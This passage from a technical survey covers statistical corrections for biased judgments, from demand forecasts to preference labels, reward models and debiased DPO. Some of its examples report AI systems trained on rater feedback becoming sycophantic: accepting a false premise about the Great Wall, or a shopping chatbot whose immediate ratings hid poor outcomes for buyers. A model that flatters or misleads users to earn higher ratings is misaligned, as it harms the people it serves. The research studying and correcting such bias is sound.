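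Theil's correction assumes that the error changes linearly with the judgment. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, examined forecasts in which it did not. They used 3,012 monthly forecasts for 254 products at Company A and 7,544 for 413 products at Company B, both distributors of consumer goods. At both companies, software first predicted the next month's demand from past sales. Staff then raised or lowered the prediction if they had information the software didn't use, such as an upcoming promotion.

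These adjustments were useful but too large. Demand tended to be lower than the forecasts staff had raised and higher than those they had lowered. The excess grew nonlinearly with the size of the adjustment. For very large adjustments, the expected error was nearly as large as the adjustment itself, so on average those adjustments contained almost no information.

The researchers therefore changed Theil's method in two ways. They predicted the forecast's error from the size of the adjustment, rather than the outcome from the final forecast, and they fitted curves instead of a straight line. One version used a power function with separate parameters for upward and downward adjustments. The other used local smoothing, which estimates each point on the curve mainly from nearby cases and doesn't assume a particular formula.

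Each product's history was too short for this, so they pooled all the products. To make a product that sells thousands of units comparable with one that sells dozens, they divided each error and each adjustment by the software's average absolute error for that product. After fitting the curve, they multiplied the predicted error by the same number and added the result to the forecast.

They fitted the curves on about 80% of Company B's data and tested them on the rest. The median absolute percentage error was 17.9% for the software alone, 16.0% after the staff's adjustments, 14.9% after correction with the power function and 14.4% after correction with smoothing. The correction improved accuracy by roughly as much as the staff's adjustments had. They estimated that about 10% of the error in the staff's forecasts was predictable.

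Davydenko and colleagues did not test a straight line on the same held-out data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the curve. They also do not say whether the test cases came after the cases used for fitting. If both sets covered the same months, the test would not show whether the correction still works after the staff's habits change.

Upward and downward adjustments may need separate corrections for another reason. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Effective forecasting for supply-chain planning*, collected more than 12,000 forecasts from four companies and found that staff used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news. A single regression line fitted to all the forecasts would correct those based on good news too little and those based on bad news too much.

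### When the bias is deliberate

The studies so far treat any consistent gap between judgments and outcomes as a mistake. Goodwin (1996) pointed out that the gap may be intentional. Companies often call a number a "forecast" when it is a choice about how much to make or order. If running out of stock costs more than having some left over, a sensible manager will aim high. Theil's correction would then remove a bias that was there for a good reason.

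Suppose a shop's monthly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit of unmet demand costs $3 and each unsold unit costs $1. By a standard result in inventory theory, the shop should stock enough to meet demand with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, which is about 113 units. Over many months, a manager who orders this amount will appear to overestimate demand by an average of 13 units. Lowering the orders to 100 to remove this apparent bias would raise the average cost from about $25 to $32 a month.

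A code reviewer might do something similar by giving low scores to doubtful programs, because approving a broken program is worse than rechecking a working one. The scores would be biased as predictions of whether the programs work, but the reviewer might have good reasons for giving them.

Past judgments and outcomes can't show by themselves whether a bias is deliberate. A manager who orders 113 because of the costs leaves the same record as one who is too optimistic. Many managers probably do both, since people who know that shortages are expensive may still misjudge how far to raise an order.

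Goodwin's solution avoids separating the two. It first applies the statistical correction to turn the decision back into a forecast, then uses a mathematical model to calculate the best decision given that forecast and the costs. The first step removes any deliberate margin, and the second adds back one of the right size. The second step also requires an estimate of how uncertain the corrected forecast is, which the scatter around the regression line provides.

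Goodwin applied the procedure to a manufacturing company's monthly decisions and concluded that it could bring substantial improvements. Blanc reports that corrected forecasts could have reduced the costs of making too much or too little by 26% to 54%, depending on the relative costs of a shortage and a surplus. These savings are hypothetical, since Goodwin calculated them from past data and the company did not change its production. The procedure also requires somebody to state the costs, which is feasible for unsold stock but much harder for something like a misleading medical answer.

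### Correcting or combining

Averaging a judgment with a forecast from a statistical model, such as one that extrapolates past sales, can also improve it. Unlike a correction, which can remove bias but adds no information, averaging adds information from the second forecast and reduces random error when the two forecasts make different mistakes. But it only reduces the judge's bias without removing it. If the statistical forecast is unbiased, an equal-weights average halves the mean bias, which reduces its contribution to the squared error to a quarter.

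Suppose a judge has a random error of 100 and no slope bias. A statistical forecast of the same quantity is unbiased and has an error of 150, and the two forecasts' errors are unrelated. The table compares the methods for a small and a large mean bias, ignoring the error added by estimation.

| Method | Error when the judge's mean bias is 5 points | Error when it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 125 | 500 |
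| Statistical forecast alone | 150 | 150 |
| Corrected judgment | 100 | 100 |
| Average of judgment and statistical forecast | 69 | 163 |
| Average of corrected judgment and statistical forecast | 63 | 63 |

Averaging does much better than correcting when the bias is small, but worse when the bias is large. In the large-bias case, the average is even less accurate than the statistical forecast alone. Doing both gives the best result in each case.

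The gain from averaging depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the error in the last row rises from 63 to 93, which is only slightly better than the corrected judgment alone. Forecasters who look at the same past sales as the software are likely to share some of its errors.

Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies of ways to combine judgment and statistics. They concluded that combining them usually improves accuracy when the experts know the subject, but reduces it when the judgment is biased. The example above shows how biased judgment can reduce accuracy.

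*The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* (Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor, 1986) tested two groups in a laboratory, each using two judgmental methods to forecast 68 monthly series from a well-known forecasting competition. The participants knew nothing about what the series represented. Combining their forecasts with statistical ones reduced the average percentage error by about 7%. In a separate study of earnings forecasts for 96 firms over eight years, combining analysts' forecasts with statistical ones reduced this error by 5.2%, compared with 2.1% for combining two statistical forecasts and 0.6% for combining two groups of analysts. These results support the idea that combining forecasts is most useful when they come from different kinds of sources.

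These percentages make combining look safer than it is, because they compare the combined forecast's error with the average error of its component forecasts. An equal-weights average can never do worse than that, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel and errors in the same direction are averaged. A company with a good forecaster needs to know whether the average beats that forecaster, which these percentages don't measure. In a study of warehouse planners who forecast one day ahead, the combined forecasts were 15.8% more accurate than the typical component, but the planners' own forecasts were better for highly variable series.

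People are also poor at combining forecasts in their heads, a problem that a fixed formula avoids. In an experiment that Armstrong and Collopy describe, participants made a forecast, saw a statistical one, and then gave too much weight to their own, even after learning how inaccurate it had been.

A single regression can remove linear bias from judgments and choose the weights for combining them with a statistical forecast. The equation is outcome = a + b × judgment + c × statistical forecast. It has three numbers to estimate, so it needs more past cases than Theil's correction. Equal weights need no past cases, and Armstrong and Collopy recommend them as the benchmark, especially for uncertain or unstable series.

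Equal weights are hard to beat in practice, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) links the puzzle to errors that carry over from one period to the next, which make ordinary least squares less efficient at estimating the weights. It therefore proposes a further correction to the combined forecast.

Correcting and combining can also produce almost the same formula. Davydenko and colleagues note that a straight line fitted to Company B's errors would come very close to an older rule of thumb, "50% model, 50% manager." If half of each adjustment is error on average, the corrected forecast keeps the other half, which makes it the simple average of the software's forecast and the staff's.

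## Applying outcome regression to preference data

Theil's correction requires outcomes, which most preference labels lack. For some kinds of prompts, though, a developer can check which response was better.

### What can serve as an outcome

Correctness is easiest to measure for code, since a developer can run every program against a set of tests. It is nearly as easy to measure for math and science questions with known answers. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a benchmark for reward models, includes both kinds of task. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and each of the 81,760 responses is labeled correct or incorrect. If raters scored a few hundred of these responses, a developer could regress correctness on their scores.

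A fact-checker can look up whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but predictions can take a long time to resolve. If a response forecasts an election, no one can check it until election night, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it.

A user's later experience can also serve as an outcome. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies AI agents that learn from feedback on finished tasks, reduces the outcome to a single bit indicating whether the task ended in the right state. In a real business, that bit might come from a customer confirming that a problem is solved or a reviewer signing off on the work.

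Later experience can differ a lot from a first impression. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 participants shop with the help of a chatbot for products that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and their average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. The other half used a chatbot trained on ratings that took the result of the purchase into account. Their average hardly moved, from 3.69 to 3.71. The regret rate, which came from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. (The ratings used in training came from a language model playing the customer, but the participants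 in this test were people.)

Each of these outcomes covers only part of what makes a response good. Code can pass its tests and still be unreadable. If raters give such code low scores, a regression on test results will remove their preference for readability as if it were a bias, just as Theil's correction would remove a manager's deliberate safety margin.

### Selective labels

A developer who relies on users' experience sees outcomes only for the responses that somebody used. If a user runs the code in response A and ignores response B, nobody learns whether B would have worked. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem. Its example is bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes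 the same problem at a company that made small loans, which had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers had approved.

Missing outcomes can make an accurate rater look biased. Suppose a rater scores programs by their chance of working, and 80% of the programs scored 80 work, as do 40% of those scored 40. Users run every program scored 80, but they skim the programs scored 40 and run only those that look sound. Out of 100 programs scored 40, they run 30 of the 40 that work and 15 of the 60 that don't. The success rate in the developer's records for a score of 40 is therefore 30/45, or 67%. A line fitted to these records has a slope of 0.33 instead of 1, and Theil's correction would raise every score of 40 to 67.

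The distortion arises because users chose programs partly by what they saw at a glance, which the records don't contain. If they had picked 45 of the 100 programs at random, about 40% of their picks would have worked and the line would have been right. Choosing responses by their recorded score alone therefore doesn't cause this distortion, as long as users try some responses at every score. D'Amour makes the same point about loan officers, who may respond to "intangibles" that nobody writes down.

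Without further assumptions, the records show only that the true success rate at a score of 40 is between 30% and 85%, because the 55 programs that nobody ran might all have failed or all have worked. The slope is therefore between 1.25 and −0.13, so the developer can't be sure that higher scores go with better programs. D’Amour explains this method of calculating bounds, which assumes first that every unseen case turned out badly and then that every one turned out well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives only a range when the person choosing has unrecorded information. It gets a single answer by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether the outcome is observed is unrelated to what it is, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

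A developer can make those assumptions true by choosing at random which response to show. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube logs every recommendation together with the probability that it was shown. The standard correction weights each outcome by one over that probability, so a response with a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times. This works only if the probability is above zero, and no responsible developer would show users dangerous medical advice to measure the harm. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail in such cases, even if the records are complete. They propose using consistency among experts to make up for some of the missing outcomes. For preference labels, this would reintroduce any bias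 the experts share.

Checks that don't require anyone to use the response avoid the problem within each prompt, because a developer can test all 32 responses as easily as one. But these checks are available mainly for prompts whose answers can be verified, and raters who judge code well may still judge advice poorly.

### Why a straight line doesn't change the ranking

Suppose the developer has perfect outcomes for every response and knows a and b exactly. Theil's correction replaces each score r with a + b·r. For two responses A and B, the corrected difference is

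(a + b·rA) − (a + b·rB) = b·(rA − rB).

If b is positive, the difference between the corrected scores has the same sign as rA − rB, so the correction doesn't change which response scores higher. The corrected scores therefore agree with the same preference labels as before. If the developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, they will keep the same response with or without the correction.

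The proof extends to any curve that always rises, including curves like those that Davydenko and colleagues fitted to demand forecasts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat this as an advantage in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because its exact scores don't matter for picking the best one. But it also means that correcting a bias by applying such a curve to the score alone cannot repair a wrong order.

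Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so the correction does have an effect there. With corrected scores, the developer's objective, average reward − β × KL, becomes

a + b × average reward − β × KL = a + b × (average reward − (β/b) × KL).

The constant a is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and neither does multiplying the whole bracket by a positive b. The best policy is therefore the one that the original scores would have produced with a penalty of β/b instead of β. Rafailov and colleagues generalize the result for a by proving that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

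In the Great Wall example, the starting model accepted the false premise 20% of the time, and training with β at 0.1 raised this to about 94%. If Theil's correction gives b = 0.3, the figure falls to 46%. Raising β to 0.33 without the correction would have had the same effect. Both changes also weaken everything useful that the policy could have learned from the labels. No positive b brings the figure below the original 20%, because the response that accepts the false premise still scores higher. Developers usually choose β by trying several values, so they may end up with the same policy whether or not they correct the scores.

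A curve can do more than rescale the penalty, because it changes some gaps between scores by a larger factor than others. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a curve that flattens high scores so that training gains little from improving a response that is already good. Other methods discard the original scale. *InfAlign* (2024) converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 so that the starting model's responses are spread evenly over that range. Any increasing transformation of the scores gives the same result, so correcting them with one beforehand would have no effect.

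### When the correction still matters

The proof assumes that the same a and b apply to both responses, which often isn't true when a developer pools scores from several raters. Suppose a generous rater gives program A 70 and a strict rater gives program B 60. If past test results give the lines 29 + 0.3 × J for the generous rater and 20 + J for the strict one, the corrected scores are 50 for A and 80 for B, and the order reverses. Preference labels avoid part of this problem because one rater judges both responses, so any constant in that rater's scores cancels.

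Scores for different prompts may also need different corrections. As *Transforming and Combining Rewards* points out, adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the labels. So a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a proof don't show that the poem is the better response. This matters if a developer uses a single cutoff to choose which responses to keep as training data or have a person check. If outcomes exist for each type of prompt, fitting a separate regression line for each type can convert the scores to a common scale, such as the chance that the response is correct.

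Sun and colleagues suggest another way to link prompts, by having raters directly compare responses to different prompts. They expect these comparisons to be easier because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In one version of their model, doubling the standard deviation of quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67.5% to 77.8%. The model seems optimistic in assuming that raters can compare a poem with a proof as reliably as two poems when the gap in quality is the same.

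The scale also matters when a developer adds two rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. The slope b then affects how much extra helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety.

Finally, if b is negative, the correction reverses the ranking. In Liang and colleagues' simulated training runs, customers' immediate satisfaction rose steadily while the value they got from their purchases fell. A line fitted to the averages from successive stages of training would therefore slope downward, and using it as the correction would train the chatbot to leave customers dissatisfied. But the slope describes only the responses used to fit it. A policy trained to earn low ratings would soon write very different responses, many of them both unpleasant and useless.

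The result was less dramatic in the test with human shoppers. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the value of the purchase. A regression slope of zero would give every response the same corrected score, which amounts to discarding the ratings. Liang and colleagues instead replaced the immediate ratings with judgments collected after showing the evaluator a simulated result of the purchase.

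### Adding length to the regression

A developer can change the order of responses to the same prompt only by adding information that the score doesn't contain. This information can be a *cue*, a measurable feature of the thing judged, such as a response's length.

Let q be the true quality of a response and l its length, both measured from their averages in standard deviations. Each has a variance of 1, and they are independent, so longer responses are no better than short ones. A rater judges quality perfectly but also likes length, and gives the score

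J = q + 0.5·l.

The rater's error is 0.5·l, with a mean square of 0.25. All of this error is systematic because the rater would overrate the same long responses again.

Theil's decomposition instead classifies most of this perfectly consistent bias as random error. The mean bias is zero because length averages zero. The scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their covariance with quality is 1, so the slope is b = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The slope bias is (1 − 0.8)² × 1.25 = 0.05. The squared correlation between scores and quality is also 0.8, so the random error is (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.20, or four-fifths of the total error of 0.25.

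Theil's correction multiplies every score by 0.8. This helps on average, because responses with high scores tend to be long and therefore overrated. But it reduces the score of a short, excellent response just as much as that of a long, mediocre one with the same score. It leaves an error of 0.20. It also doesn't change the ranking, so under a normal distribution, about 15% of randomly chosen pairs are still in the wrong order after the correction.

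Regressing quality on both the score and the length gives

q = 1 × J − 0.5 × l,

which removes the error completely. The table applies this to two responses.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Length | 0 | 1 |
| Rater's score | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| After Theil's correction | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| After regression on score and length | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The rater prefers B because it is longer. Theil's correction narrows the gap and keeps the mistake, while the second regression puts A first.

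If longer responses really were better on average, this regression would still subtract only the 0.5·l that the rater added without good reason, because the equation J = q + 0.5·l would still hold. It uses outcomes to separate useful length from length that raters merely like. Methods that remove the influence of length without outcomes, which a later section covers, can't easily do this.

The same approach works for pairs. A developer who knows which response in each pair was really better can fit

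P(A better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(rA − rB) − c·(lA − lB))),

where r is the reward model's score and c measures how much to adjust for a difference in length. Without the length term, this formula can make the probabilities more or less extreme but always favors the response with the higher score. With it, the verdict can change. Outcomes for a fairly small sample may be enough to estimate two coefficients, and the next section shows how to use such a sample to correct a much larger set of labels.

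Real raters don't judge quality perfectly, so some error would remain even with the right cue. A bias toward another feature, such as flattery, would also stay in the scores unless the developer measured that feature too.

### Recent versions for AI training

Several recent methods apply regression or calibration to AI feedback, though most fit the opinions of people or of another model instead of independently established outcomes. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusts a reward model's scores to each rater's use of a rating scale. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores that language models give as judges. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains *autoraters*, language models that choose between two responses in place of human raters, to predict what share of a population would prefer each response.

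The table shows one result for each method and separates the size of the errors from the ranking.

| Method | What it predicts | Error before and after | Ranking before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj: a line for each rater | Each rater's own scores, from 0 to 100 | Root mean squared error 25.52 → 23.33 | Correct pairs 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Sahoo and colleagues: regression on score and explanation | Human ratings of summaries | Mean squared error 6.35 → 2.63 | Kendall's τ 0.272 → 0.214 |
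| Sahoo and colleagues: comparison of two responses | Which response has no planted flaw | – | Correct pairs 64.8% → 78.3% |
| Li and colleagues: rescaled confidence | Votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean squared error 0.116 → 0.084 | Agreement with majority 80.7% → 80.7% |
| Li and colleagues: reinforcement learning | Votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean squared error 0.116 → 0.076 | Agreement with majority 80.7% → 87.1% |

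Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

Raj starts from a reward model trained on the pooled labels in PRISM and fits the line rating = α × reward + β separately for each of 1,394 raters. These lines are unreliable when each person has given only a few ratings, so Raj moves each one toward the average line, a technique known as empirical Bayes shrinkage. The weight on a rater's own slope is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² (unrelated to Kendall's τ) is the variance of the slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the rater's own slope and the average. Raj shrinks the intercepts in the same way. The shrunken lines outperformed a single line shared by all raters once there were five ratings per person. Without shrinkage, individual lines needed 20 ratings per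 person to match the shared line.

The error fell by 8.6% compared with the single line, and by 7.6% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. Most of the improvement came from the intercepts, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. The method therefore mainly adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others, a difference that cancels when one person compares two responses. Raj proves that the ranking can't change if all the slopes are positive. One rater's slope was slightly negative, but the share of correctly ordered pairs still didn't change.

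The method doesn't always reduce the error. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses that Raj grouped by prompt instead of by rater, the method reduced the error in predicting coherence ratings by 42% with one reward model but increased it by 171% with another.

Raj does report better rankings after relabeling the preference pairs with the corrected scores and training a new model on them. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 percentage points with one model and 12.9 with another. But for any rater with a positive slope, the corrected scores order a pair exactly as the uncorrected reward model does. If each pair comes from a single rater, the gain must come almost entirely from replacing the raters' choices with the reward model's. Relabeling the pairs with the uncorrected scores would be a simple test of this.

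Raj's target also limits what the method can fix. The method predicts how a particular person will rate a response, so if that person overrates flattery, an accurate prediction will include the same bias.

**Correcting AI judges.** Sahoo and colleagues have a language model score a response and explain the score. They convert the explanation to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and regress human ratings on the score and the embedding. The explanation plays the same role as length in the example above, since it can contain information that the score leaves out. For summaries rated from 1 to 7, 859 human ratings were enough to reduce the mean squared error of Prometheus, a model built for judging, by more than half.

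The explanations probably contributed little to the reduction in error. The correlation with human ratings hardly changed, from 0.317 to 0.323. By Theil's formula, the error that remains after a straight-line correction is (1 − r²)·sA², where sA² is the variance of the human ratings. The final error of 2.626 implies that this variance was at most about 2.93, so a straight line fitted to Prometheus's original scores would have left an error of about 2.64 or less. The ranking of the summaries got somewhat worse, while the ranking on HelpSteer2 improved, with Kendall's τ rising from 0.134 to 0.187. The regression minimizes squared error, which does not guarantee a better ranking.

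The version for pairs has the judge score and explain each response separately, then predicts directly which response is better from the scores and the difference between the two embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues tested it on Offset Bias, a dataset that pairs a good response with a fluent one containing a serious error. Its labels come from how the dataset was built, so they are closer to real outcomes than ratings are. With about 680 training pairs, accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points for Prometheus and 18.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model. These are large gains, but the dataset's creators designed it to fool AI judges, which leaves unusual room for improvement.

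Results were weaker on Nectar, where the target is GPT-4's rankings. Prometheus reached 71.1%, against 70.7% when it compared the two responses directly. Llama fell from 71.0% to 63.5%.

**Predicting the split in opinion.** Li and colleagues test the effect of a slope correction alone. *Temperature scaling* divides an autorater's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This is the same as multiplying by a positive b, so it makes an overconfident autorater less confident without changing its choice. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, it reduced the squared error by 28% and didn't change agreement with the majority. Gemma still gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time when the two responses swapped places.

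Reinforcement learning can change the verdicts because it retrains the whole model. Li and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is its stated probability that response B is better and y is 1 if a voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If a share s of voters prefer B, the expected value of (p − y)² is (p − s)² + s·(1 − s), which is smallest when p equals s. The model therefore earns the highest expected reward by stating the true share, even with only one vote per pair. After this training, Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders 89.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning with one vote on each of 50,000 prompts also worked better than ordinary supervised training with ten votes on each of 5,000, which produced 83.1% agreement with the majority. Because the training methods also differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more prompts.

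Li and colleagues generated the votes by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as a variety of people. They also tested the trained models on PandaLM, a dataset in which three people judged each pair. Gemma agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Since they didn't report a result for Gemma before training, it is unclear how much of its lead came from the new method.

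Even with human votes, a perfectly calibrated autorater would reproduce any bias that the voters share.

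## Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A developer who has outcomes could train on them directly instead of the raters' judgments. Developers often do this for code and math, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

The objection is weaker where outcomes are scarce or slow. A specialist may need an hour to check a medical answer, while a rater can compare two answers in a few minutes. The developer may then have trusted verdicts on 400 pairs and only raters' clicks on another 10,000. Training on the 400 alone discards any information in the clicks. Pooling everything lets the raters' bias outweigh the trusted verdicts, because the clicks outnumber them 25 to 1.

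*Prediction-powered inference* combines a large set of cheap labels with a *trusted sample*, a small set with outcomes or carefully checked labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions and few laboratory measurements, but the arithmetic works for any cheap label.

### Estimating a win rate

Suppose the developer wants to know how often a new model's response is better than the old model's. The method estimates this from the cheap labels, measures their average error on the trusted sample, and subtracts it:

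estimate = average cheap label − average of (cheap label − trusted label) in the trusted sample.

In the large set, raters prefer the new model in 62% of pairs. In the trusted sample, they prefer it in 252 of 400 pairs (63%), but it is better in only 212 (53%) according to careful checks. The raters therefore overstate its win rate by 10 points, and the corrected win rate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

The margin of error depends on how often raters and checkers disagree. Say they disagree on 80 of the 400 pairs, with raters alone favoring the new model in 60 and checkers alone favoring it in 20. For yes/no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate as

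p·(1 − p)/N + (d − Δ²)/n,

where p is the cheap win rate, d the rate of disagreement, Δ the mean bias, and N and n the sizes of the cheap and trusted sets. Here that gives a margin of 4.4 points.

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels alone | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| Trusted labels alone | 53% | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 52% | ±4.4 points |
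| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 52% | ±3.9 points |

The raters' labels alone give the most precise estimate, but it is wrong. The corrected estimate removes the bias but is only modestly more precise than one from the trusted labels alone. Without the raters, a developer would need about 500 checked pairs to get a margin of 4.4 points, so the raters' 10,000 labels replace about 100 checks.

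The last row adds a weight λ:

estimate = average trusted label + λ × (average cheap label in the large set − average cheap label in the trusted sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the raters. The bracketed term is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the cheap labels are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). Angelopoulos (2023) introduced the tuned version in *PPI++* because the original can do worse than using the trusted labels alone when the cheap ones are inaccurate.

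When the cheap set is very large, the best λ is the covariance of the two kinds of label divided by the variance of the cheap ones, which is the slope b in Theil's correction. The tuned estimate is therefore the same as fitting Theil's line on the trusted sample and applying it to the average cheap label. The original version fixes the slope at 1 and corrects only the mean bias. According to *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025), survey statisticians have used both for decades, calling the original version the difference estimator and the tuned one the generalized regression estimator.

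The link to Theil also shows how much the cheap labels can help. The variance of the tuned estimate is (1 − r²) times that of the trusted labels alone, where r is the correlation between cheap and trusted labels. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to having 10% more trusted labels, 0.6 to having 56% more, and 0.9 to having about five times as many. If raters are barely better than chance, the objection is nearly right and the developer loses little by ignoring their labels. *ABC-Align* cites a related limit that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025: if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

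The developer also has to estimate λ from the trusted sample, and a bad estimate adds error. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed labels, tuning λ beats using the trusted labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 trusted pairs and 0.05 for 400. Theil's correction has a minimum sample size for the same reason.

Two mistakes can ruin the correction at any sample size. The first is to choose the trusted pairs by something related to their outcomes, such as which responses users decided to act on. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that every method they compared was biased in such cases, including using the trusted labels alone. The second is to train the cheap labeler and measure its error on the same trusted labels, which makes the labeler look more accurate than it is and the confidence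 intervals too narrow.

### From an average to a training loss

Training a reward model means minimizing an average loss, so the same subtraction applies:

loss = average loss with cheap labels − average of (loss with cheap label − loss with trusted label) in the trusted sample.

On average this equals the loss the developer would have computed with a trusted label on every pair.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use a loss of this kind for image generators and work out its effect on a single label. If n of M pairs have trusted labels, those pairs get the target

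cheap label + (M/n) × (trusted label − cheap label),

and all other pairs keep their cheap label. Suppose 400 of 10,000 pairs have trusted labels, so that M/n is 25. A rater chose the flattering response, coded 1, and the checker chose the other, coded 0. The target for this pair is 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24.

A label of −24 offsets the errors in similar pairs that nobody checked. Among 25 pairs in which raters made the same mistake, about one has a trusted label, and its corrected label is −24. The other 24 keep the wrong label of 1, so the average of all 25 is (24 − 24)/25 = 0, which is correct.

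Unlike Theil's line, this correction can reverse a ranking. In the Great Wall example, raters preferred the agreeing response in 60% of pairs, which gave it a lead of 0.41 points. If the trusted sample shows that the agreeing response is better in only 10% of such pairs, the corrected loss changes that lead to log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2 points. The developer doesn't have to name flattery or measure it as a cue, because the reward model takes the responses as input and can learn which kinds do worse under the trusted labels. But the correction can only fix mistakes that appear in the trusted sample, and one that affects 1 pair in 1,000 will usually be absent from a sample of 400.

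Extreme targets also make training unstable. On a pair with a target of −24, the loss falls without limit as the model's probability for the rater's choice approaches zero. A large model that can memorize 400 pairs could lower its loss this way without learning anything general. Pham and colleagues' convergence theorem excludes this by assuming that the model's scores are bounded. In practice, practitioners have to limit the scores some other way, such as by stopping training early.

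### Debiased direct preference optimization

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, February 2026, revised December 2026) develops a version for language models. An AI judge labels a large set of pairs, and both humans and the AI judge label a small set. For each pair in the small set, the method calculates the direct preference optimization loss twice, once with each label. The residual is the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label, and the method subtracts the average residual from the loss on the large set.

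The human labels may come from an old public dataset whose responses differ from those of the current model. If the AI judge's errors depend on the kind of response, their average in the old dataset will then be wrong for the new one. So the method weights each human-labeled pair by how much more likely its two responses are under the new source than under the old:

w = (new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B).

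Suppose flattering responses make up 20% of the old dataset and 40% of the current model's output, and the sources are otherwise alike. A pair of flattering responses gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, a mixed pair gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and a pair with no flattery gets 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. If the old dataset contained no flattering responses, weighting could not make up for their absence. Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart.

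Their main theorem compares the trained policy with the best one under the same objective. The gap in average reward is at most of the order of

(1/(β·ε)) × [(v/N)^¼ + (v·ν/n)^¼ + √ν × error in the weights],

where N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, ν is the rate at which they disagree, v measures the complexity of the model, β is the drift penalty, and ε is a lower bound on the starting model's probability for any response. If the weights are exactly right, the gap shrinks to zero as both sets grow, even if the AI judge stays biased. More AI labels shrink only the first term. To halve the second, the developer needs 16 times as many human labels, or 4 times as many under stronger assumptions that turn the fourth roots into square roots.

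The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Its bound also gives little information about the size of the gap in practice. A language model can write so many different responses that the least likely one has a probability close to zero, and dividing by ε makes the bound very large.

Xia and colleagues deliberately biased the AI judges toward the first response, the longer one, or the one the judge was most likely to generate. The biased judges' labels matched the trusted ones on 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model's output for movie reviews and against responses from the dataset for the other two tasks.

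| Task and evaluator | Pooled labels | Debiased method | Trusted labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews, reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
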